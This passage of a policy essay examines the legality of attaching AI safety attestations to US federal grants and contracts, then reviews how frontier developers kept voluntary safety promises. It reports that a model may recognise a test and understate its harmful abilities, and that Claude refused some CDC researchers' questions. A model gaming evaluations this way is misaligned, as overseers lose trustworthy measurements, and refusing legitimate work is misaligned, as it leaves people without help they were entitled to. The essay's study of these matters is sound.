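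In Speiser v. Randall (1958), California argued that a property tax exemption for veterans was a privilege it could withhold from those who refused to sign a loyalty oath. Justice William Brennan answered that denying the exemption to people because of what they said would discourage speech much as a fine would. The benefit was not a cash payment, so the same rule would probably cover time on a public computer.

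Brennan assumed that California could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was a crime, but he objected to the procedure. Even after a veteran signed the oath, the assessor could investigate him and make him prove that he had advocated nothing forbidden. Brennan wrote that someone who expects to carry that burden "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Aid groups in Nepal later showed similar caution when they stopped making abortion referrals that the Mexico City policy allowed.

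The Court had upheld the non-Communist affidavit for union officers in 1950, but Brennan distinguished that case because an officer met the requirement by signing, and prosecutors had to prove any lie in a criminal trial. By this reasoning, an AI safety condition is more likely to be upheld if a signed form establishes eligibility until the government proves the form false. Requiring a laboratory to convince an official that its publications were harmless would be harder to defend. But *Speiser* protects speech, so an agency can still ask an applicant to prove that it keeps pathogen data on a secure server.

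### Recruiters on campus

Many American law schools barred employers from recruiting on campus if they discriminated against gay people. The schools applied this policy to the armed forces, which at the time excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, under which a whole university could lose money from several federal departments if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. An association of law schools and professors, the Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), sued.

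All eight justices who took part in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) sided with the government. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress could have used its power to raise armies to order universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. He wrote that the law affected what schools had to do, "not what they may or may not say". Schools had to send emails and post notices for recruiters, but these gave facts such as the time and place of a recruiter's visit, and professors could still denounce the military's policy.

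*FAIR* is the most helpful precedent for a government that wants conduct attestations. The condition in that case applied to the whole university, not just to the departments that received the money. Congress probably has the power to order frontier developers to test models they sell across state lines, and if it does, it can also make testing a condition of a grant. *FAIR* is less helpful to an agency that acts without Congress.

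### A pledge of belief

The 2003 law on HIV funding required the pledge against prostitution and also barred recipients from spending the money to promote prostitution. The American groups that sued accepted the spending limit but objected to the pledge, because it could alienate the sex workers they served and would restrict what they said at conferences that private donors paid for.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held, six to two, that the government could not require groups to pledge opposition to prostitution as a condition of federal funding. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Congress could define what a programme pays for, but wrote that it could not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". The pledge reached speech outside the programme because a group cannot oppose prostitution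 when it spends federal money and claim to be neutral the rest of the time.

The government had suggested that a group could sign the pledge and let a separate affiliate say something else. Roberts thought this would not help. If the public saw the affiliate as independent, the group still could not express its own view, and if the public saw the two as one organisation, the group would look hypocritical.

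Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, considered the pledge a reasonable way to choose partners. He argued that a government promoting healthy eating does not have to hire a society of gourmets and may prefer groups that share its aims. By that reasoning, a government could prefer researchers who take AI risk seriously. Under the majority's ruling, an agency can still judge applicants by their plans and past work, which are better evidence of whether they will do the job than a pledge, because anyone can sign a pledge.

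The condition on the HIV groups and the one in *FAIR* both applied to the recipient's whole organisation. The law schools lost because they only had to give recruiters access, while the HIV groups won in 2013 because the pledge required them to profess a belief. Foreign organisations remained bound by the pledge, however, so a foreign AI laboratory working abroad with American money might have no free-speech claim either.

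### The certification in Executive Order 14173

Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed on 21 January 2025, directs every agency to put two terms in each contract and grant. The first requires the recipient to certify that it runs no "programs promoting DEI that violate any applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws". The second requires it to agree that obeying those laws is material to the government's decision to pay, and is meant to make False Claims Act cases easier to win.

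The city of Baltimore, a professors' association and an association of university diversity officers challenged the order. A district judge in Maryland blocked the certification nationwide that February. The region's appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, suspended his decision within weeks and overturned it on 6 February 2026.

The Fourth Circuit first decided that the challengers had a real injury and could sue. According to the opinion in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, published on FindLaw, they faced a "lose-lose-lose choice". They could change their programmes in order to sign, sign without changes and risk a false certification, or give up the money. Their choice resembles that of the invented laboratory in the vague case, except that these recipients did not know whether their current conduct was lawful.

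The challengers lost on the merits because they had made a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a rule for everyone based on its wording. The certification mentions only programmes that break discrimination law, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives nobody a right to break that law. The certification covers all of a recipient's programmes, including those without federal money, which gave the judges "some pause, but not enough".

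The court did not decide which DEI programmes are illegal. If an agency misreads the law, a recipient can contest that reading when the agency takes action against the recipient. Ropes & Gray points out that this does little to resolve the three-way choice, because a recipient may have to sign first and defend its programmes later in a False Claims Act case.

The judges also disagreed about how much the certification would frighten recipients. Judge Allison Rushing, who agreed with the result, called the fear that officials would use it against lawful speech "pure speculation". Chief Judge Albert Diaz, who wrote the main opinion, also wrote a separate one describing evidence that officials had ended important programmes because of keywords. The certification's wording makes Rushing's view easier to defend, but experience with the Mexico City policy suggests that Diaz's view better fits how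 recipients behave.

#### The Illinois case

Another court had already reached the opposite result. Chicago Women in Trades, a non-profit that prepares women for jobs such as plumbing and welding, sued over the same order. In April 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly stopped the Labor Department from requiring the certification. He reasoned that even advocating illegal acts is protected speech "unless it rises to incitement", as quoted in Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades*. Kennelly focused on the word "promoting", while the Fourth Circuit focused on operating a programme that breaks the law.

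The government asked the judge to limit the order to the organisation that had sued. He refused in October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*, he believed the organisation could get complete relief only if the order protected all recipients. As long as his order stands, even a Labor Department grantee in Virginia, where the Fourth Circuit's ruling applies, does not have to sign.

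The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Pressed on ‘Illegal’ DEI Initiatives at Seventh Circuit* (2026) reports that Judge Ilana Rovner asked at the hearing on 30 January 2026, "What type of DEI activities are still lawful, if any?" National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026) reports that the judges questioned both sides but criticised the government more sharply because it had not defined the line between lawful and unlawful DEI activities. No ruling appears to have come by late November 2026, so the certification's status still differs between agencies.

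The Supreme Court has not settled the question either. On 16 November it declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, a case that University of California researchers brought after agencies cancelled their grants. This leaves in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that cancelling grants because of their "equity" viewpoint probably violates free speech, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). It does not mean the justices agree with the ruling. Four days earlier, Seventh Circuit judges had sounded doubtful about a similar argument in a case over education grants, Bott (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*.

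### Vague words and definitions

The constitutional ban on vague laws is weaker when the government awards money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that arts grants should take "general standards of decency" into account. The Court acknowledged that such wording might be too vague for a criminal law. But grant-makers also have to judge "excellence", and denying an artist a grant is not a criminal punishment.

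*Finley* concerned how officials choose among applicants. A recipient who signs an attestation faces more risk than an applicant because it may owe triple damages, so courts have some reason to ask for clearer wording. Judge Dabney Friedrich asked for it when she blocked the 2025 school certification.

A later order shows how a definition can help. In March 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to make contractors promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which the order defines as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity" in hiring, contracting and similar decisions. Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland refused to block the order on 14 October. He called the phrase itself "far from self-explanatory" and thought it might well have violated the First Amendment without the definition, according to National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive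 Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*. But the definition uses "disparate treatment", an established legal term for intentional discrimination, which was already illegal.

Abelson also read the clause as covering only work under the contract that contains it. He wrote that government punishment of a contractor for speech elsewhere "may well be unconstitutional retaliation". The government conceded that contractors could research diseases that affect one race more than others and could talk about past racial disparities. The challengers dropped the case two weeks later and cited these concessions, according to National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*. They had failed to stop the clause, but contractors can now rely on the narrower reading if an agency goes further. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia have a separate challenge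 pending.

### Notice, authority and reasons

An agency can respect free speech and still lose because it had no power to impose the condition or imposed it carelessly.

The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state its conditions on grants to states unambiguously, because a state cannot agree to terms it does not know about. In 2006 the Court applied this rule to parents who had won a dispute with a school district over their disabled son's education. It held that they could not recover the cost of an expert, because the law did not make clear that states accepting the money would have to pay such costs. A state university could make the same argument if an agency decided, halfway through a grant, that "testing" had always meant testing by an outside laboratory.

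The Court has also limited how much Congress can use funding conditions to pressure states. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5% of some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition was related to road safety. In 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, if they refused to expand the programme. An AI safety condition on a few research grants would be far below that limit.

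Executive agencies need authority from Congress to add their own conditions to grants. On 29 June 2026 a federal judge in Seattle stopped agencies from enforcing DEI and "gender ideology" conditions against Seattle and several other local governments. The agencies had not identified a law that let them impose the conditions across so many programmes, and the conditions had "no apparent relationship" to the grants, according to Mondaq's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape The Trump Administration’s DEI Executive Orders*. The order protects only the governments that sued.

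An agency's ability to justify an AI safety condition would therefore depend heavily on the programme's purpose. NSF could fairly easily explain why a group that trains a chemistry model on a public computer should test the model. The housing department would struggle to explain why a city must attest to the safety of its chatbots to receive money for repairing a shelter. The CREATE AI Act would help an agency justify conditions on access to the national computing resource, because it would require officials to set safety and ethics requirements for that resource.

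Conditions on federal contracts can also exceed what the law authorizes. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19, relying on a law that lets the president make government purchasing economical and efficient. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement because they doubted that the law gave him that power. A safety attestation about the model an agency is buying is much more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccination requirement was, but a clause covering every model the seller has ever made would be easier to challenge.

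#### The health and housing conditions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", usually meaning that the agency gave no good reason for it or ignored something important. Twenty-two non-profit organisations that help homeless people and victims of domestic and sexual violence used this rule to defeat new conditions on federal health and housing grants. The conditions required them to follow present and future executive orders as the agency directed, certify that they obeyed anti-discrimination law, and not use the money to promote "gender ideology".

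On 14 August 2026 Judge Melissa DuBose of the federal court in Rhode Island struck down the conditions for three reasons, according to Wiley's *Federal Court Vacates HHS and HUD Grant Conditions Tied to DEI* (2026). The agencies had given no reason for the conditions beyond matching the president's orders, had not considered recipients that had built their programmes around the old terms, and had not considered the practical difficulty of obeying the new ones. One difficulty was that the housing department's own regulations required shelters to serve people according to their gender identity, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates DEI Conditions, Compliance Certification Connected to HHS, HUD Grants*.

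The ruling covers every recipient of these grants, not just the 22 organisations. Until a higher court reverses it, the agencies cannot withhold payment or bring False Claims Act cases based on the conditions. But old agreements may still contain the conditions, so Wiley advises recipients to ask for a change or for written clarification of whether the conditions apply.

The court in DuBose did not decide whether the agencies had authority to set the conditions or whether the conditions were constitutional, so the agencies could try again with better reasons. An agency that wanted AI safety attestations could easily learn from their mistake by explaining what harm it hopes to prevent, applying the condition to new awards first, and looking for conflicts with its existing rules. For example, a laboratory might have to keep complete logs of a medical model's use for safety auditors but also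 delete patients' data under existing privacy rules.

### Government-wide rules still pending

Two proposals would change the terms of most federal grants. In January 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the system where applicants register for federal money, proposed adding the administration's view of discrimination to the standard statements that grant applicants renew each year. Its February draft lists practices that "may" be illegal, including racial preferences in scholarships or hiring. The draft also covers crimes that threaten public safety and the hiring or harbouring of illegal immigrants.

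The draft is narrower than Executive Order 14173 in some ways. It covers discrimination only in running federally funded programmes, and it does not declare the statement material under the False Claims Act. A single form would save universities from dealing with different wording at each agency. But Ropes & Gray warns that, depending on the final wording, recipients might have to attest to an interpretation of the law that neither Congress nor the courts have adopted. One disputed sentence would then affect all of a university's federal grants. Comments closed on 30 March, and it is unclear whether GSA has settled on a final text.

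The other proposal, the Uniform Grants Regulation of May 2026, binds nobody until a final version takes effect. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revise the government-wide grant rules so that agencies could end a discretionary grant for convenience, including when it no longer suited their priorities. If the final regulation gives agencies this power, an agency that disliked a laboratory's safety record could end its grant without showing that an attestation was false. Supporters can argue that federal contracts have allowed termination for convenience for decades. Universities can object that they rely on grants to hire staff and admit doctoral students for several years, and that the threat of losing a grant at any time may make them more cautious than any written condition would.

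### Three AI statements

Suppose the agency that funds the hypothetical chemistry group is also considering whether to require three broader statements from every recipient. Each would appear on the application form, and a false one could lead to a False Claims Act case.

A requirement that developers attest "Our models are safe" would probably fail a legal challenge unless the agency defined "safe". The DEI certifications survived because they referred to discrimination law, which has statutes and decades of court decisions behind it. No federal law defines when an AI model is safe. Some people would call a model safe if it refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, while others would also want proof that it could not deceive its operators.

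The government could cite *Finley* to argue that funders may use loose standards. That argument would be stronger if safety were only one factor in choosing between applications and a wrong answer did not carry triple damages. A court could also avoid the constitutional question by finding, as DuBose did, that the agency had ignored the difficulty of complying. If a court upheld the attestation requirement, it would still be hard to enforce, because a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe would not have lied.

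A condition requiring developers to attest that "We ran these tests and attach the results" would probably survive a legal challenge. The statement covers only what the developer did and found, so a developer can sign it while believing that the tests are pointless or that the government worries too much about AI. The agency would need authority from Congress, a list of the tests and a reason for choosing them. Its safest option would be to ask only about models that the public money helps to train or that the government buys. *FAIR* suggests that Congress could also require tests of a recipient's other models.

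A developer might still argue that the government is forcing it to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. A model's score on a chemistry test is much closer to a plain fact, but a required report on whether a model is politically biased would face the same objection.

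Courts would almost certainly strike down a requirement that American recipients declare "We support the government's AI safety policy," because it has the same fault as the pledge against prostitution. A laboratory could not support the policy in its application and criticise it in a newspaper without looking dishonest. Each policy change would also make the statement harder to sign, since a researcher who signed under a president who favoured strict testing might find herself supporting the opposite after the next election.

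Recipients that the government pays to speak for it are an exception. An advertising agency hired to explain the policy to the public can't use the money to argue against the policy. The government could also require the chemistry group to follow a published safety policy in its government-funded work, because the group could follow the policy and still say it was wrong.

### Conditions on European Union money

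EU law has no exact counterpart to the American doctrine. It mainly requires that a condition rest on EU legislation, treat applicants alike, and be suitable for its purpose without going further than necessary. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression, and any limit on it has to meet a similar test. Under these rules, applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, assess the ethical issues in their own projects, and universities need a gender equality plan, which would be a much more contested condition in Washington. The EU also attaches conditions to money for its member states. In 2022 its highest court rejected challenges from Hungary and Poland to a law that lets the EU suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget, but stressed that there must be a genuine link between the breach and the budget. By analogy,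 a requirement to test an AI model that EU money paid for should be easy to justify, while a declaration of support for the EU's AI policy would restrict expression without making the model any safer.

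## How AI developers have kept written safety promises, and what outsiders can check

Frontier developers have signed safety statements since 2023, but almost none of these were tied to funding or penalties, unlike the attestations of universities and defence contractors. Their record therefore shows how they behave when little forces them to keep a promise. They might take a funding condition more seriously, or they might have lawyers find the easiest way to make the attestation true.

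### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights, the trained numbers needed to copy a model. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

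Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers scored each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

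The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had only five months to publish anything, compared with at least 15 for the others. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero, and the best three each showed evidence for two of the three indicators. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average would have been under 21% even if all five companies that scored above zero had matched the best three. The next-worst score was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they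 earned by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that produced either, so they met the commitment by default. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

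A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish the details. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything, either. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, the first seven resemble the laboratory that already runs the tests and can sign at no extra cost.

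*MIT Technology Review* had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly agrees with the scores. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and that companies report on each promise, for example six months after signing. Such reports would at least distinguish companies that had done nothing from those that had not publicized their work.

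### A safety policy and its exceptions

Developers also write their own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers harms as severe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To find out what the April 2025 version binds the company to do, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action.

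One analysis concluded that OpenAI's safety framework requires no evaluations. The framework requests some in three of the 24 categories in MIT's catalogue of AI risks, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board's safety committee may reverse his decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

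Parts of this reading are too harsh. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't require anything because it is "nothing more than a PDF file", but the strictest policy a company could write would also be just a document. They claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capability for severe harm, but in the text they quote, OpenAI only stops tracking that level. They also describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, based on a May 2024 announcement, but OpenAI reorganised the committee without him that September.

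OpenAI's Preparedness Framework plainly lets the chief executive overrule the safety group. If an agency asked OpenAI to attest that it "follows its Preparedness Framework", the company could sign truthfully even if he had rejected every recommendation the group made that year. Coggins and colleagues studied only the framework's wording, so they don't show that he has ever overruled the group.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives such policies some legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

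### A fifth of the computing power, and a promise to pause

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

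*Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to the same report, nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2024 without breaking its promise.

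In August 2024 Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", so the resources could now go to any team whose work counted as safety. The new version was potentially more generous because it covered OpenAI's computing resources in general, not just the power it had secured by July 2023. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, as in the scenario that Gan uses to study how laboratories divide it, a fifth of today's stock would be only 2.5% of the stock in 18 months, while a fifth of all computing power would grow with the total. Outsiders could check neither version because OpenAI did not publish the figures.

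Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with the models' dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that no single company could meet the old policy's strongest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. It replaced the pledge with a promise of public roadmaps for safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

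This argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. To its credit, Anthropic changed the published document openly, so anyone could compare the two versions. But outsiders could not have tested the old pledge while it was in force, because Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

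### Who signed the European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

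The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others were small companies with no model covered by the safety chapter, so signing required little of them on safety. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts, especially on copyright, went too far and would harm innovation. Meta refused the whole code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

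Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does, whereas a university that turns down a grant avoids the grant's conditions. Signatories gain a more predictable relationship with the regulator, since the Commission said it would concentrate on whether they followed the code. The Commission's power to fine model developers was due to start only in August 2026, so for the first year a signature was mostly a statement of intent.

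### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most expensive refusal by an AI developer was Anthropic's rejection of terms that would have removed safety limits. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's rules for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

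In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

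Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government held that elected leaders and the military, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems. Thayer (2026) makes the strongest practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise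 the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its product will work when needed.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

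#### Two courts

The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misapplied the first law. Officials had worried that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot inspect. The court accepted that the department may choose its suppliers but found the broad punishment illegal.

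On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as covering unreliable suppliers as well as hostile ones. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

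The majority also held that Anthropic lost its place in the supply chain because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This is the main factual disagreement between the two courts, and it is hard to resolve because Anthropic gave the same reasons for its public position and its refusal.

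On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second label remains in force.

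#### The price of refusing

The model of a recipient's choice treated the outside option as fixed, but the Pentagon made Anthropic's much worse after it refused. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that expected similar treatment might sign a condition it considered wrong or did not intend to keep. An agency that wants honest attestations would therefore do better if recipients believed they would lose only the contract by refusing.

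Because of the label, the department also asked other contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A contractor may find it hard to sign this conduct attestation with confidence, since a tool it bought from someone else might run on Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses and check the scope of any certification before signing.

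Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week that it refused to give up its two limits on military use. An agency relying on the company's general reputation for caution could not have predicted which commitment it would keep.

### What an outsider can check

Some of the promises in these cases leave more evidence than others. The table ranks seven kinds of safety statement from easiest to hardest to check. No study has ranked them, and the order of the middle four is a matter of judgement.

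| Statement | What an outsider could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Job logs, chip counts, cloud bills | Says little about the purpose |
| Tests run | Dated logs, test code, the model version | The developer may run a weak test |
| Results repeated by an outside evaluator | The evaluator's own run on the same version | The model may behave differently in a test |
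| Security controls | System settings, access lists, attempted break-ins | Conditions can change the next day |
| Incident reports | Reports compared with logs and staff accounts | Nobody files the missing ones |
| Share of resources spent on safety | Accounts, project lists, staff interviews | People disagree about what counts |
| Intentions | Past behaviour, at best | They can change without leaving a record |

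#### Computing power and tests

An operator can measure computing power, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, as Gan notes. This is why the EU and California use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Checking is harder when a developer owns its chips, because the auditor then depends on the developer's records.

Outsiders with access to a developer's logs can fairly easily confirm that it ran a test on a certain date, but it is harder to confirm that the test was a serious attempt. A developer could ask a model for a dangerous recipe once, in plain English, or spend two months trying to get round the model's refusals, and in either case report that it ran a test and the model did not help.

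An outside evaluator who repeats a developer's safety tests can catch weak testing and false scores. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warn that a model may recognise a test and understate its harmful abilities. The evaluator could then reproduce the developer's result exactly, and both would be wrong. They call for tests that still work on such models, and for secure access that lets independent testers look more closely. They also note that developers now use AI for some of their own safety checks, which makes those checks harder for people to verify.

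#### Security and incidents

The companies scored lowest on security in the White House study, partly because the researchers could use only public documents. An assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement can see far more. Before the dispute, the Defense Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support classified work, and the government had approved Claude at its highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. Other agencies could rely on such approvals without publishing details that would help a thief. These assessments can be costly for small firms, as the suspended CMMC programme for defence contractors shows.

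Incident reports are hard to trust, because an agency that receives none can't tell whether the developer is safe or is failing to report incidents. Reporting deadlines help only if the developer knows about the incident. The EU code sets deadlines by severity, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some serious injuries. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

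Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude. The version for national-security customers recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Its ban on mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing it. If the department had broken the ban, Anthropic might have learned of it only from news reports. A developer in this position could honestly attest that it knew of no incidents, but the agency requiring the attestation would learn almost nothing from that.

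#### The share spent on safety

An agency might find the share of spending that goes to safety research an attractive measure because it is a number. Gan calculates from one frontier laboratory's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers, but the accounts can't show how much of that was safety research.

Safety and capability work overlap even when nobody mislabels a project. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so that the models would do what people wanted. The same method made chatbots useful enough to sell. An auditor in 2021 could reasonably have counted such a project as safety work, product development or both.

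In Gan's model, if safety work does not speed up capabilities, a regulator can fix a constant safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work, and lose little. If it does, the same rule may bring dangerous capabilities forward, so the regulator needs to know how large the effect is before choosing the share. The model is simplified and its risks are assumed, so it is better for identifying which factors matter than for setting a percentage.

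#### Intentions

Statements of intention come last because evidence can rarely contradict them. OpenAI may have fully intended in 2023 to provide a fifth of its computing power, and Anthropic may have fully intended to pause. Bad intentions are also hard to prove, as the government found in the Pentagon case. After it dropped its technical argument in California, its remaining argument was that it could not "trust" Anthropic, citing the company's hostile remarks in the press. The court did not think these remarks were evidence that the company would sabotage its own model.

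### Who could do the checking

Government institutes are the most obvious candidates to check developers' safety claims, since they can handle secret information and don't depend on developers for income. The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends largely on developers' consent for early access. The June 2026 order on frontier models kept this voluntary approach for the classified cyber tests. A grant or contract could require access as a condition of funding, although the institute would still need enough skilled testers.

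The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents from a model's provider, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. These powers also apply to developers that haven't signed the code of practice, such as Meta.

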